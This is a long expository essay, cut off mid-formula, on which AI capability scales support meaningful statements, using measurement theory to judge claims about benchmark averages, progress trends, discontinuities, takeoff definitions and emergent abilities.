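# Which scales of AI capability are meaningful for safety decisions

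## Scales, permitted rescalings and meaningful statements

A scale of AI capability is a rule for turning what an AI system can do into a number. Developers, outside evaluators and regulators use many such rules, from counting correct answers on a test to estimating how long a task the system can finish. The numbers inform safety decisions such as whether to release a system, how heavily to guard it, and when to stop and test again. They also affect the debate over whether AI progress is smooth or comes in jumps, because the same series of systems can improve steadily on one scale and suddenly on another. Measurement theory, a body of mathematics developed around physics and psychology, offers a way to tell which statements about these numbers describe the systems and which only reflect how someone chose to number them.

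A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, such as several hundred programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. Developers train large language models, which underlie current chatbots and coding agents, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training.

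### From observed relations to numbers

Measurement starts from relations that people can observe without numbers. For example, one rod may extend past another when they are laid side by side, and two rods laid end to end may match a third. The first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, 1971) treats measurement as the construction of a mapping from objects to numbers that preserves such relations. The longer rod gets the larger number, and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers. A representation theorem gives the conditions that the observations must satisfy for such a mapping to exist. A uniqueness theorem states how much the possible mappings can differ from one another. For rods, any two mappings that preserve both the order and the addition differ only by a positive multiplier, which is why metres and feet serve equally well.

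The same procedure applies to AI models. Suppose we observe only which of two models does better on some set of tasks, and there are no ties. If the results are consistent, so that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C, then we can number the models so that the better of any two has the higher number. One way is to give each model the number of rivals it beats. (If A beats B, A also beats every model that B beats, so A's number is higher than B's.) If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no numbers fit, because A's number would have to be larger than itself. Even when numbers do fit, they are not unique, because the results fix only their order. Three models could be numbered 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 900, and the head-to-head results give no reason to prefer either set.

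Restricting the numbers further requires richer observations. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) uses the example of a listener who judges whether the difference in pitch between two sounds is smaller than the difference between two others. If enough such judgements are consistent with each other, the gaps between the numbers have to match them too, which rules out most relabellings. Additive conjoint measurement achieves the same result using the joint effect of two attributes. For AI models, the equivalent would be an observation that A's lead over B in ability exceeds C's lead over D, which a ranking does not provide.

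### The types of scale

The usual classification of scales came out of a dispute in psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured at all, and its 19 members still disagreed in their final report of 1940. One member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus is meaningless until someone explains what it would mean to add two sensations. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement and only some of them involve addition. The kinds differ in how freely one can change the numbers without losing anything they represented. Such a change is called a permitted rescaling, or technically an admissible transformation.

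Stevens described the first four types in the table below, and Suppes and Zinnes listed the fifth separately.

| Scale | Permitted rescaling | Example | What the numbers support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals | More or less |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Comparing gaps |
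| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | Length | "Twice as much" |
| Absolute | None | A count of objects | The number itself |

Length is measured on a ratio scale because we can choose the unit but not the zero. Zero length is zero in both feet and metres. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales because the zero is also a choice. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and no experiment on the weather would favour one zero over the other. Stevens gave a quick way to classify an unfamiliar scale. If the scale serves its purpose just as well after a constant is added to every value, it is not a ratio scale. If it also does so after every value is squared, it is not even an interval scale.

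Suppes and Zinnes made this account more precise in a way that matters for AI. A column of numbers has no scale type by itself, because the type also depends on which observed relations the numbers represent and which numerical relations are meant to mirror them. They also differed from Stevens on counting. He had called cardinal number the foremost ratio scale, but they pointed out that a count leaves no unit to choose. Krantz and colleagues then set out the axioms and proofs at length. A later handbook chapter, *Representational Measurement Theory*, presents the whole effort as partly an answer to people who had correctly noticed that the classical models of physical measurement suit psychology badly, but had wrongly concluded that sound psychological measurement is impossible.

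### Meaningful statements

Suppes and Zinnes defined a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted rescaling of the numbers in it. In this technical sense, a meaningful statement need not be true or sensible. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) observe in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* that "A mouse weighs more than an elephant" is meaningful, since it is false in both kilograms and pounds.

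Temperature illustrates the test. If yesterday's maximum was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110, the ratio is 1.10. In Celsius the same maximums are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15, so "today was 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" is true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. If three successive days reach 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second, and converting to Celsius gives 0.95 again.

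The test of meaningfulness applies to a whole statement, not to each arithmetic operation in it. The claim that January's average maximum temperature was higher than February's is meaningful on an interval scale, even though computing an average involves adding temperatures, because shifting the zero moves both averages by the same amount. The claim that two days' maxima add up to more than a third day's is not meaningful, because shifting the zero changes the sum by twice as much as it changes the third day's maximum.

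Suppose graders mark answers to dangerous questions on a five-level ordinal scale from 1 (useless) to 5 (as good as an expert's), and they have been told only that each level is better than the one below. Model A gets a 1 and a 5, and model B gets a 3 and a 4, so B has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3. But the top level could have been labelled with any number above 4. If it had been labelled 9, A would have the higher mean, 5 against 3.5.

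A has the higher mean exactly when the step from level 4 to level 5 is larger than the step from level 1 to level 3. With the usual labels those steps are 1 and 2, so B wins. If the top level is labelled 9, the steps are 5 and 2, so A wins. If it is labelled 6, the models tie. Because nobody measured the steps, "B has the higher mean" is not a meaningful statement about these grades. "A gave the best answer", "A gave the worst answer" and "both of B's answers reached level 3 and only one of A's did" are all meaningful. Some comparisons of means are meaningful too. If B had received a 3 and a 5, its mean would be higher than A's under every increasing relabelling, because its lower grade would be higher than A's lower grade and their top grades would be equal.

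The median usually avoids this problem, though small samples can be an exception. When the number of answers is even, the median is by convention halfway between the two middle ones, which again assumes something about the size of the steps between answers. Ferrante and colleagues give a similar example of two wineries that produce five bottles each, graded by sweetness class. When each class is labelled by its upper sugar limit, the first winery has the higher average, 14.6 to 14.2. Squaring the labels keeps the classes in the same order but gives the first winery the lower average, 305.8 to 534.2. The first winery has the higher median in both cases.

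### Score, ability and consequence

Much confusion about AI numbers comes from failing to distinguish between a score, the ability people take it to show, and the consequences they care about. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, with twenty in each of five difficulty bands. Three models each solve every problem up to and including some band and none beyond it, for scores of 40, 60 and 80. These scores are valid as counts. The strongest model solved twice as many problems as the weakest, and no permitted rescaling would change its 80 to another number.

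Suppose, though, that the benchmark had forty problems in the fourth band instead of twenty. The same models would then score 40, 60 and 100. The strongest model's lead over the middle one would double, although neither model had changed. The order would stay the same, since each model still solves everything the next weaker model solves and more. If the number of problems in each band was chosen only for convenience, the score is only an ordinal measure of ability, though it is still a valid count of problems solved.

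Even ranking AI models by capability can fail in practice, because real models miss some easy problems and solve some hard ones. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a system may lead on some tasks and lag on others, in which case there may be no single ranking from less to more capable. Perrier also borrows a distinction from measurement science between an instrument's indication, here the raw benchmark score, and the measurement outcome, here the capability inferred from it. That inference requires a statistical model connecting the two, and its reliability depends on the quality of that model.

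If the problems in the benchmark are software flaws to exploit, a company's defenders care about something like the chance that a break-in succeeds, or the damage to expect over a year. A scale in such units is a consequence scale. Zero damage is a true zero, and "twice the expected damage" is meaningful. Neither the score nor the ability determines a position on this scale. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, offers a parallel from cycling, where the last kilometre of a race is as long as the first but may demand more resilience and more energy from the rider's muscles, which kilometres do not measure. Similarly, solving twenty more problems might leave the chance of a break-in unchanged or might multiply it, and we cannot determine which from the benchmark alone.

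### Lord's objection

The best-known attack on this way of thinking is a comic story, Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A professor teaches that test scores must not be averaged because they are merely ordinal, but he averages them in secret. After he retires, he sells two-digit shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen buy 1,600 of them and complain that theirs are too low. The professor protests that shirt numbers cannot be added, but a statistician averages them anyway. The machine's full stock has a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16, while the freshmen's numbers have a mean of 50.3. For a sample of 1,600, that gap is ten standard errors, and the chance of one so large in a random draw is below 1 in 100 whatever the distribution. The statistician concludes that someone tampered with the machine, and argues that the calculation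 works the same way wherever the numbers came from.

The story has force because shirt numbers form the weakest kind of scale, yet arithmetic on them led to a sound conclusion. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, trace the flaw in the story to what that conclusion is about, which is the machine rather than the players. The numbers are nominal as names for players, but nobody in the story uses them to draw an inference about the players' identities. As draws from a machine, the same numbers measure how far somebody has biased it towards low values, and bias has more structure than identity. If the output of two machines is mixed half and half, the mean of the mixture lies midway between their two means. Mixing plays the same role here as laying rods end to end does for length. Zand Scholten and Borsboom use it to prove that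 the mean measures bias on an interval scale, so the statistician's arithmetic was permissible.

The reply seems right, and it applies directly to AI. A statement about an average benchmark score can be sound as a claim about performance on that benchmark but unsound as a claim about ability. Zand Scholten and Borsboom report that Lord partly conceded the point in a 1954 follow-up. He agreed that anyone who wants a conclusion about an ordinal property to hold regardless of the scale should use methods that rely only on order.

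Practical objections are harder to dismiss. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complained in 1993 that the typology had dominated social statistics for almost fifty years even though the classical criticisms of it remained unanswered. Real data also often fit none of the types neatly, and other statisticians have found that the supposedly improper methods mostly agree with the proper ones. Stevens had already conceded much of this. He thought banning means on ordinal scales would probably serve no good purpose, since they often lead to fruitful results, and said only that such means are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Zand Scholten and Borsboom add that psychological research would stop if everyone first had to prove what type of scale they had. They ask researchers to commit to a scale type, argue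 for it, and check whether their conclusion depends on the numbering. These objections count against a blanket ban on averages, but they don't justify a conclusion that reverses under a relabelling nobody can rule out.

### The dispute over search-engine metrics

Researchers who evaluate search engines have also argued about which scores can be averaged. Their work closely resembles AI benchmarking, because they test many systems on a shared set of queries and use average scores to decide which system is better. One of their common metrics, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. A page of results scores 1 if the first result is relevant, 0.5 if the first relevant result is second, 0.25 if it is fourth, and 0 if no result is relevant. In 2017 Norbert Fuhr told his colleagues to stop computing it. The score falls by 0.5 when the first relevant result moves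 from first place to second, and by the same amount when it moves from second place to not appearing at all, so in his view the metric is ordinal and nobody should average it. Tetsuya Sakai disagreed and defended the metric as useful in practice.

Ferrante and colleagues tested how much the choice of scale affects comparisons between search systems. They proposed to "intervalize" a metric by listing every possible page of results, sorting the pages by the metric, and replacing each score with its place in the sorted list. They then compared systems on standard test collections using the original and the converted scores. On average, the conversion changed about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly, with some differences becoming significant and others ceasing to be. This is strong evidence that the choice of numbers affects published conclusions, but weaker evidence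 that the converted numbers are better. Evenly spaced places in a list measure usefulness on an interval scale only if each place up the list adds the same amount of usefulness, and sorting the pages doesn't establish that.

Moffat made a version of this complaint and defended the existing metrics. In his example, a university has four grades of professor, paid \$700, \$750, \$850 and \$1,000 a week. The grades are ordinal, but the provost can average the salaries because the university really pays those amounts. Similarly, a search company might survey impatient users and learn that they value a page at 1 cent when the first result is relevant, half a cent when the second is, and a third of a cent when the third is. For those users, reciprocal rank would measure value, and it would be valid to average it. In Moffat's view, any assignment of numbers to categories is valid if there is an outside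 reason for each number.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, answered that having a rationale for the numbers does not confer a scale type, and that an interval scale requires equally spaced steps. Moffat has the stronger argument on spacing, since a set of temperatures or salaries can be unevenly spaced and still lie on an interval scale. The reply also quotes Stevens as writing that on an ordinal scale "the successive intervals on the scale are unequal in size", but his full sentence says that means on an ordinal scale are in error *to the extent that* the intervals are unequal, which allows that they may be equal. Ferrante and colleagues do have a point that a plausible story is not enough. Moffat's survey is imaginary, and without a real one the cents are only labels. The dispute continued at least until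 December 2023, when *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023) again argued for reciprocal rank.

Moffat's salary example suggests a remedy for an AI rubric. If the evaluators had established that a level 3 answer saves an attacker ten hours of work and a level 5 answer saves two hundred, they could average the hours. The result would be a meaningful statement about time saved, but not about the average of the levels.

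### A measurement theory for AI

Perrier's 2025 paper tries to apply this apparatus to AI research as a whole. Perrier describes current evaluation as a wild west of results that nobody can compare, and sorts some familiar quantities by scale type. Model architectures are nominal and leaderboards ordinal. Training time, energy use and the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) are on ratio scales. Perrier's hypothetical example of an interval scale is a capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer ability and question difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The quantities on ratio scales, the strongest in this list, are all resources that go into a model, while the measures of ability are on weaker scales or have yet to be built. The paper outlines a research programme and does not prove that any ability meets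 the necessary conditions.

Its most usable idea is that anyone who makes a measurement claim must declare four things: the objects and the relations observed among them, the number system, the mapping from one to the other, and the rescalings that would leave the information unchanged. For the five-level rubric, the objects are answers and the relation is "better than"; the numbers are 1 to 5 with their usual order; the mapping is the graders' judgement; and the permitted rescalings are all the strictly increasing ones. If the permitted rescalings were declared, a reader could see before any model was tested that a ranking by mean grade might depend on which numbers label the levels.

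## Which claims about smooth or abrupt progress survive rescaling

A trajectory is the series of values that a capability measure takes over time, or as training compute or model size increases. People call trajectories steady, accelerating or levelling off. They also say that a new system came years ahead of trend, or that capability doubles every few months. Each of these claims needs a certain type of scale. On any weaker scale, whether the claim is true depends on how someone chose to label the levels.

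### Straightening any rising curve

Suppose a developer's best model scores 10, 20, 40 and 80 on some measure in four successive years. If the scale is ordinal, we can replace these numbers with any others in the same order. The table shows two replacements, one of which is the base-2 logarithm.

| Labels | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Yearly gains | Apparent shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
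| Original | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 10, 20, 40 | Accelerating |
| Logarithm | 3.32 | 4.32 | 5.32 | 6.32 | 1, 1, 1 | Steady |
| Other labels | 10 | 17 | 22 | 25 | 7, 5, 3 | Levelling off |

Any smooth rise can likewise be rescaled into a straight line. Let f(t) be the value at time t, and suppose that f is continuous and strictly increasing. Then f has a continuous inverse, f⁻¹, which maps each value to the time at which the trajectory reached it. Higher values come at later times, so f⁻¹ is also strictly increasing and is therefore a permitted rescaling of an ordinal scale. Applying it to the trajectory gives f⁻¹(f(t)) = t, which is a straight line.

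If capability scores follow a continuous, strictly increasing curve f over time, replacing each score x by h(f⁻¹(x)) turns the trajectory into h. Here h can be a straight line or any other continuous, strictly increasing curve. On an ordinal scale, "progress is steady", "progress is accelerating" and "progress is levelling off" are therefore each true under some permitted labels and false under others. Testing more models wouldn't settle which is right unless the tests also showed how large the steps between levels are.

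### What order alone can settle

Claims about progress that use only the order of the levels survive any relabelling that preserves that order. If this year's model is better than last year's, it stays better. The date when a developer's models reached the level of a reference model also stays the same, provided that the reference model is relabelled too. A period with no change remains flat because equal values stay equal. Claims that progress was slow do not survive, since relabelling can make the same rise look steep.

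A break in a trajectory survives any rescaling that preserves order, although its size is arbitrary. If a trajectory climbs gradually towards level 1 and then jumps to level 6, the new scale must still leave room for levels 2 to 5, so some gap remains. But rescaling can also create a break where there was none. Adding 100 to every value above 50 preserves order but opens a gap in any trajectory that passes through 50. Whether a trajectory has a break is therefore independent of the scale only if the permitted rescalings are continuous.

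Economists often use this restriction for utility functions, which number bundles of goods by how much a consumer prefers them. Wakker (1991) showed that a continuous utility function is unique up to continuous, strictly increasing transformations. Besides a ranking, the restriction requires a way to say when two bundles are close. For AI, two models might count as close if they have nearly the same success rate on every task. A break also requires intermediate levels that were skipped. If no system has ever been at levels 2 to 5, the ranking gives no evidence that those levels exist, and numbering the observed levels consecutively could close the gap. A rival's model at one of those levels would rule out this renumbering.

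Order is most useful for comparing developers, because the same relabelling has to apply to everyone on the scale. It can straighten one developer's trajectory, but usually not two at once. Suppose a second developer is exactly one year behind the first, reaching 10, 20 and 40 in years 1, 2 and 3. The lag is one year under all three sets of labels, but the gap between the two developers grows from 10 to 20 to 40 with the original labels, stays at 1 with logarithms, and shrinks from 7 to 5 to 3 with the third set.

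"The follower is a year behind" is meaningful on an ordinal scale, but "the gap is closing" generally is not, unless the follower overtakes the leader. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the general rule for experiments that compare how two groups change. A relabelling can remove a difference between the two changes unless the groups' lines cross. A developer that starts behind a rival and finishes ahead therefore gained more under any increasing labels, because its gain includes the rival's whole gain and extends beyond it at both ends.

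Psychologists met the same problem when they tried to compare rates of forgetting. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) describes people who study a list of words either a little or a lot and try to recall it after a short or a long delay. The longer delay lowers the recall rate by 0.30 after little study and by 0.16 after a lot. The claim that recall fell faster after little study is meaningful because recall rates are proportions, whose scale is fixed. But the memories may have weakened equally in both groups, if the curve linking memory strength to recall is steeper in some regions than in others. Repeating the experiment with the same result would not show whether they did.

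Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, avoided this problem by comparing times instead of heights. He asked how long performance takes to fall from one given level to a lower one. If it takes longer after more study, then forgetting is slower after more study, however the levels are numbered. Finotelli and Eustache (2023), in *Mathematical modeling of human memory*, report that Loftus applied the method to a variety of data and found that better-learned material does fade more slowly. Sicherl (2011), in *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, recommends a similar comparison, called S-time-distance, for economic statistics. For AI, the method would allow the claim that one developer took six months to get from model X's level to model Y's, and another took a year.

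Lags also have limits. When only the leader has reached a level, its exact lead can't be computed yet. If its best model is eight months old and unmatched, the lag is at least eight months. When both developers score near the maximum on a benchmark, the measured lag will be close to zero, however much their models differ. A lag in months also doesn't measure how much damage the leading model could do in that time.

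### Gains and doublings

On an interval scale, every permitted rescaling preserves the ratios of gains, as it did for temperatures. It also preserves whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, which over equal periods depends only on whether the later gain is larger or smaller. For example, scores of 10, 20, 40 and 80 at equal intervals have gains of 10, 20 and 40. Doubling each score and adding 30 gives 50, 70, 110 and 190, with gains of 20, 40 and 80. Each gain is still twice the one before, so progress still accelerates.

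The values themselves no longer double, since 70 is only 1.4 times 50. People use "exponential growth" for both "each year's gain is twice the last," which needs an interval scale, and "capability doubles every year," which needs a ratio scale. Some analysts reported an acceleration on a capability index in 2024, which is a claim about gains and so needs an interval scale. The claim that AI systems can do tasks of steadily doubling length needs a ratio scale, which time provides because it has a true zero.

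"We are halfway to human-level programming" compares the gain made so far with the gain still needed, so an interval scale is enough to express it. The claim also needs a starting point and the level of human programmers on that scale, which speakers seldom give.

Even on a ratio scale, the same progress can correctly be called accelerating or steady. If a capability measures 10, 20, 40 and 80 in successive years, it gains more units each year, but its percentage growth is constant. Both descriptions remain true after a change of unit, so anyone who calls progress on a ratio scale steady has to specify whether they mean constant gains in units or constant percentage growth.

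### Ahead of trend

How early a system arrived depends on the trend it is compared with. Suppose a measure reads 10 in year 0, 20 in year 1 and 80 in year 2. A straight line through the first two points would reach 80 in year 7, so the last point is five years early. A doubling trend through the same two points would reach 80 in year 3, so the last point is only one year early.

On an ordinal scale, it is meaningless to say that the newest system is five years ahead of a straight line or one year ahead of a doubling trend. Its score of 80 could be replaced by any number above 20, and a score of 25 would put it half a year behind the straight line. On an interval scale, the straight-line claim is meaningful because it depends only on the last gain being six times the previous one. The doubling claim is still not meaningful, because adding the same number to every score changes the result.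 For example, adding 10 turns scores of 10, 20 and 80 into 20, 30 and 90. The trend that fits the first two points then grows by half each year and takes 2.7 years to get from 30 to 90, so the newest system is 1.7 years ahead.

Both figures are meaningful on a ratio scale, but they conflict. We can't use measurement theory to decide between them, because the answer depends on what would have happened without the new system. Estimating that requires evidence about the process behind the trend, or at least a record of which kind of trend has predicted well before.

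### Discontinuities in years of past progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, describes a measure of abruptness in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. For each new record, the researchers estimate the past rate of progress, calculate how many years the new gain would have taken at that rate, and subtract the years it actually took. For example, if the last record was 600 units five years ago, progress had been 2 units a year, and the new record is 800, then the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the past rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred.

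The result is in years whatever the original unit was, so ships can be compared with telegraph cables. But the conversion into years still depends on the vertical scale, because a linear trend requires an interval scale and an exponential trend requires a ratio scale. An exponential trend has the advantage of giving the same number of years for a ship's length as for the cube of its length, where a linear trend would give two different answers. This is because cubing a quantity triples its logarithm, and the factor of three cancels.

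AI Impacts chooses the shape of the trend by judgement. It assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow something else, and leans towards an exponential in ambiguous cases. This choice can decide whether progress counts as abrupt even on ratio scales such as tonnage and miles per hour, where a better scale would not help. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the steamship *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Land speed records show no discontinuity of more than ten years against a single straight line, but show four, of 12 to 25 years, if the history is split into several lines.

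AI Impacts examined AlexNet, a neural network that did unusually well in a 2012 image-recognition contest. The researchers measured its lead using the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and found no discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate on any of these scales. A conclusion that holds on three reasonable scales deserves more trust than one tested on a single scale, although here the past trend covered only two years.

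Counts of discontinuities also need careful interpretation. AI Impacts studied 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and found 39 large discontinuities. The researchers judged only 14 of these to be clear departures from a well-established trend. Some of the largest depend on which quantity is measured. Nuclear weapons put explosive energy per unit weight about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend, but the researchers found no clear progress in explosive energy per dollar. These two measures can rank the same explosives in different orders, so no order-preserving rescaling can convert one into the other, and someone has to decide which matters.

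The measure also differs from the ordinary idea of a break. If a technology made no progress for a century and then made a century's worth overnight, AI Impacts would record no discontinuity, because the technology would only have caught up with its trend. People who had to respond to the change overnight might still consider it abrupt.

### Takeoff as a race between doublings

Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) compares two ways to define its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by elapsed time: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Elapsed time is measured on a ratio scale, but his definition does not specify which events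 mark the start and end of takeoff. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, avoided this problem by defining takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

Christiano's definition needs a ratio scale, and world output has one, so converting every figure from dollars to euros at a fixed rate doesn't change when output doubles. AI Impacts checked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one apparent case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. The records from those times are so sparse that neither case is much evidence about the present.

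World output has a true zero, but that does not make it a measure of AI capability. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* notes that AI could improve gradually and barely affect the economy until shortly before transforming it. For example, if the AI-driven part of the economy starts small and quadruples every year while the rest stays at 100, total output grows little at first, then nearly quadruples each year once the AI-driven part dominates.

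| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven part | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 12.5 | 50 | 200 |
| Total output | 100.2 | 100.8 | 103.1 | 112.5 | 150 | 300 |

The AI-driven part grows at the same percentage rate throughout. Total output grows by only half in the first four years and then doubles in one, so this is not a slow takeoff under Christiano's definition. The definition and the steady growth rate are both meaningful, but the definition applies to total output and the steady rate applies to the AI-driven part. World output is also a sum of different goods weighted by their prices, so using prices from a different base year can change the growth rate. A ratio scale does not prevent this, because changing the base year is not a change of unit.

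### The horizontal axis

The shape of a curve depends on both axes. Suppose a score rises by 10 points whenever training compute grows tenfold. The score forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but it flattens quickly when plotted against compute itself, because starting from 1 unit, the first 10 points take 9 more units and the next 10 take 90. If developers increase compute tenfold every two years, the score also forms a straight line when plotted against time, rising 5 points a year. If they then stop increasing compute, the plot against time flattens, even though the relationship between compute and score hasn't changed.

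"AI progress is slowing" could refer to any of these plots. A clearer claim is that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. That claim is meaningful if the score is on an interval scale, because changing the unit of compute only shifts every logarithm by the same amount.

If the vertical scale is only ordinal, comparisons along the horizontal axis still work, as they did for time. The claim "The new training method matches the old one with a quarter of the compute" depends only on the order of the models and the ratio scale of compute. The choice of horizontal axis can also create or remove breaks. A model that looks like a leap from last year's may lie on a smooth curve when plotted against compute, if its developer used a hundred times as much.

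### Noise and sparse releases

So far we have assumed that capability trajectories are known exactly. In practice, we have imperfect test results from a few models. If we plot the capability of the best publicly available model against time, we get a staircase that stays flat until a release and then jumps. The flat stretches and jumps survive every continuous rescaling, but they mostly reflect when companies choose to release models.

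The more interesting trajectory is what developers could have built at each date or with each amount of compute. A few points cannot determine its shape, because both a smooth curve and one with a jump can be drawn through them. Testing models in between narrows the possibilities. Suppose two successive releases score 20 and 80, and the developer saved copies of the second model during its training. If the copies score 35, 50 and 65, the jump between releases came from the release schedule. If two neighbouring copies score 22 and 78, capability rose abruptly during a short stretch of training, at least on that measure.

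Random error limits the stronger claims more than the weaker ones. On a benchmark of 100 independent tasks, the score of a model that succeeds about half the time has a standard error of 5 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 7 points if their errors are independent. Detecting acceleration requires three models, so that we can compare the second gain with the first. The middle score then counts twice, and the standard error rises to about 12 points. At the usual cutoff of two standard errors, we could distinguish two models that differ by 14 points, but we could claim that progress had sped up only if the second gain exceeded the first by about 24. Random error also makes it uncertain when scores cross a threshold. If scores rise by 10 points a year, an error of 5 points moves the date by six months.

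### Scores without natural units

The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) states the problem for AI most directly. It argues that the shape of a benchmark curve tells us little unless the scores have natural units, and that most scores lack them. As in the example with five difficulty bands, the choice of tasks determines how many points each stretch of ability is worth. Lizka accepts such scores for loosely ranking models, recording milestones and measuring lags, but not for claiming that progress is slowing or that a model is halfway to some goal.

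One of the post's examples is FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. If a new model solves 60 more of them than the last one, its score jumps by 20 points. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems require. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at which problems the model solved.

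Pooling many benchmarks may not help. Lizka suspects that they share biases, so twenty benchmarks with the same trend might amount to about three independent pieces of evidence. Lizka is less concerned about measures with real-world units, such as the profits an AI agent earns or the time a task takes people. A doubling of profit or time is meaningful, but it does not show that ability doubled.

The thesis seems right about most benchmark curves, but its advice against extending trend lines is too strict. A reader commented that a line might stay straight even if someone had warped the vertical axis in some simple way to straighten it, and asked for a counterexample. The reader has a point, because a forecast can be meaningful even when the curve behind it is not. "Models will reach the level of this reference system by next June" is a claim about order and a date, so its truth doesn't depend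 on how the vertical axis is scaled. If a line drawn on a warped axis keeps predicting such dates correctly, that is a good reason to use it.

The word "simple" is essential, though, because the rescaling that straightens a trajectory is fixed only for levels the trajectory has already reached. Above them, the rescaling can continue in any increasing way, so a straight line through past data gives, by itself, no information about future progress. For example, the series 10, 20, 40, 80 exactly fits both a curve that doubles every year and a cubic curve. The doubling curve reaches 10,240 in year 10, and the cubic reaches it a little after year 18. Each becomes a straight line under its own rescaling. A forecaster would have evidence for one of the curves only if they chose it in advance and it then correctly predicted the results of new models. The same problem comes up in the debate over emergent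 abilities, where researchers changed the metric after seeing the jumps.

The table gives the results for three types of scale. On a nominal scale, only "nothing changed" would survive rescaling. On an absolute scale, such as a count of problems solved, all the claims in the table and "the score rose by 20 points" are meaningful, but only as statements about the count.

| Claim about progress | Ordinal | Interval | Ratio |
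|---|---|---|---|
| The new model is better than the old one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models passed a given system's level in March | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing changed between two dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The trajectory has a break | Only if rescalings are continuous | Yes | Yes |
| One developer is nine months behind another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A developer that overtook its rival gained more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
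| The gap between two developers is closing, with no overtaking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Progress is steady, accelerating or levelling off, in units gained | No | Yes | Yes |
| This year's gain was twice last year's | No | Yes | Yes |
| A model is halfway between two others | No | Yes | Yes |
| A system is five years ahead of a straight-line trend | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capability doubles every year | No | No | Yes |
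| A system is one year ahead of a doubling trend | No | No | Yes |
| Output doubled in four years before it doubled in one | No | No | Yes |

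## How a change of metric makes a jump appear or vanish

The best-known dispute about the shape of AI progress concerns emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Typically, every small model in a family does no better than chance on a task, while scores above some size are well above chance. Scores on three-digit addition and similar problems stayed close to zero until models reached 13 billion parameters in OpenAI's GPT-3 family (2020) and 68 billion in Google's LaMDA family. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), cites a list of 137 such abilities.

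Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have forecast these abilities by extending the trend from smaller models. One of their examples is Word in Context, a test in which the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's later model PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times the compute, beat chance without the changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested. Wei and colleagues warned that new risks could arrive in the same way.

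Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers, and to a lesser degree from testing small models on too few questions.

### From one token to a whole answer

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that this loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

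loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0.

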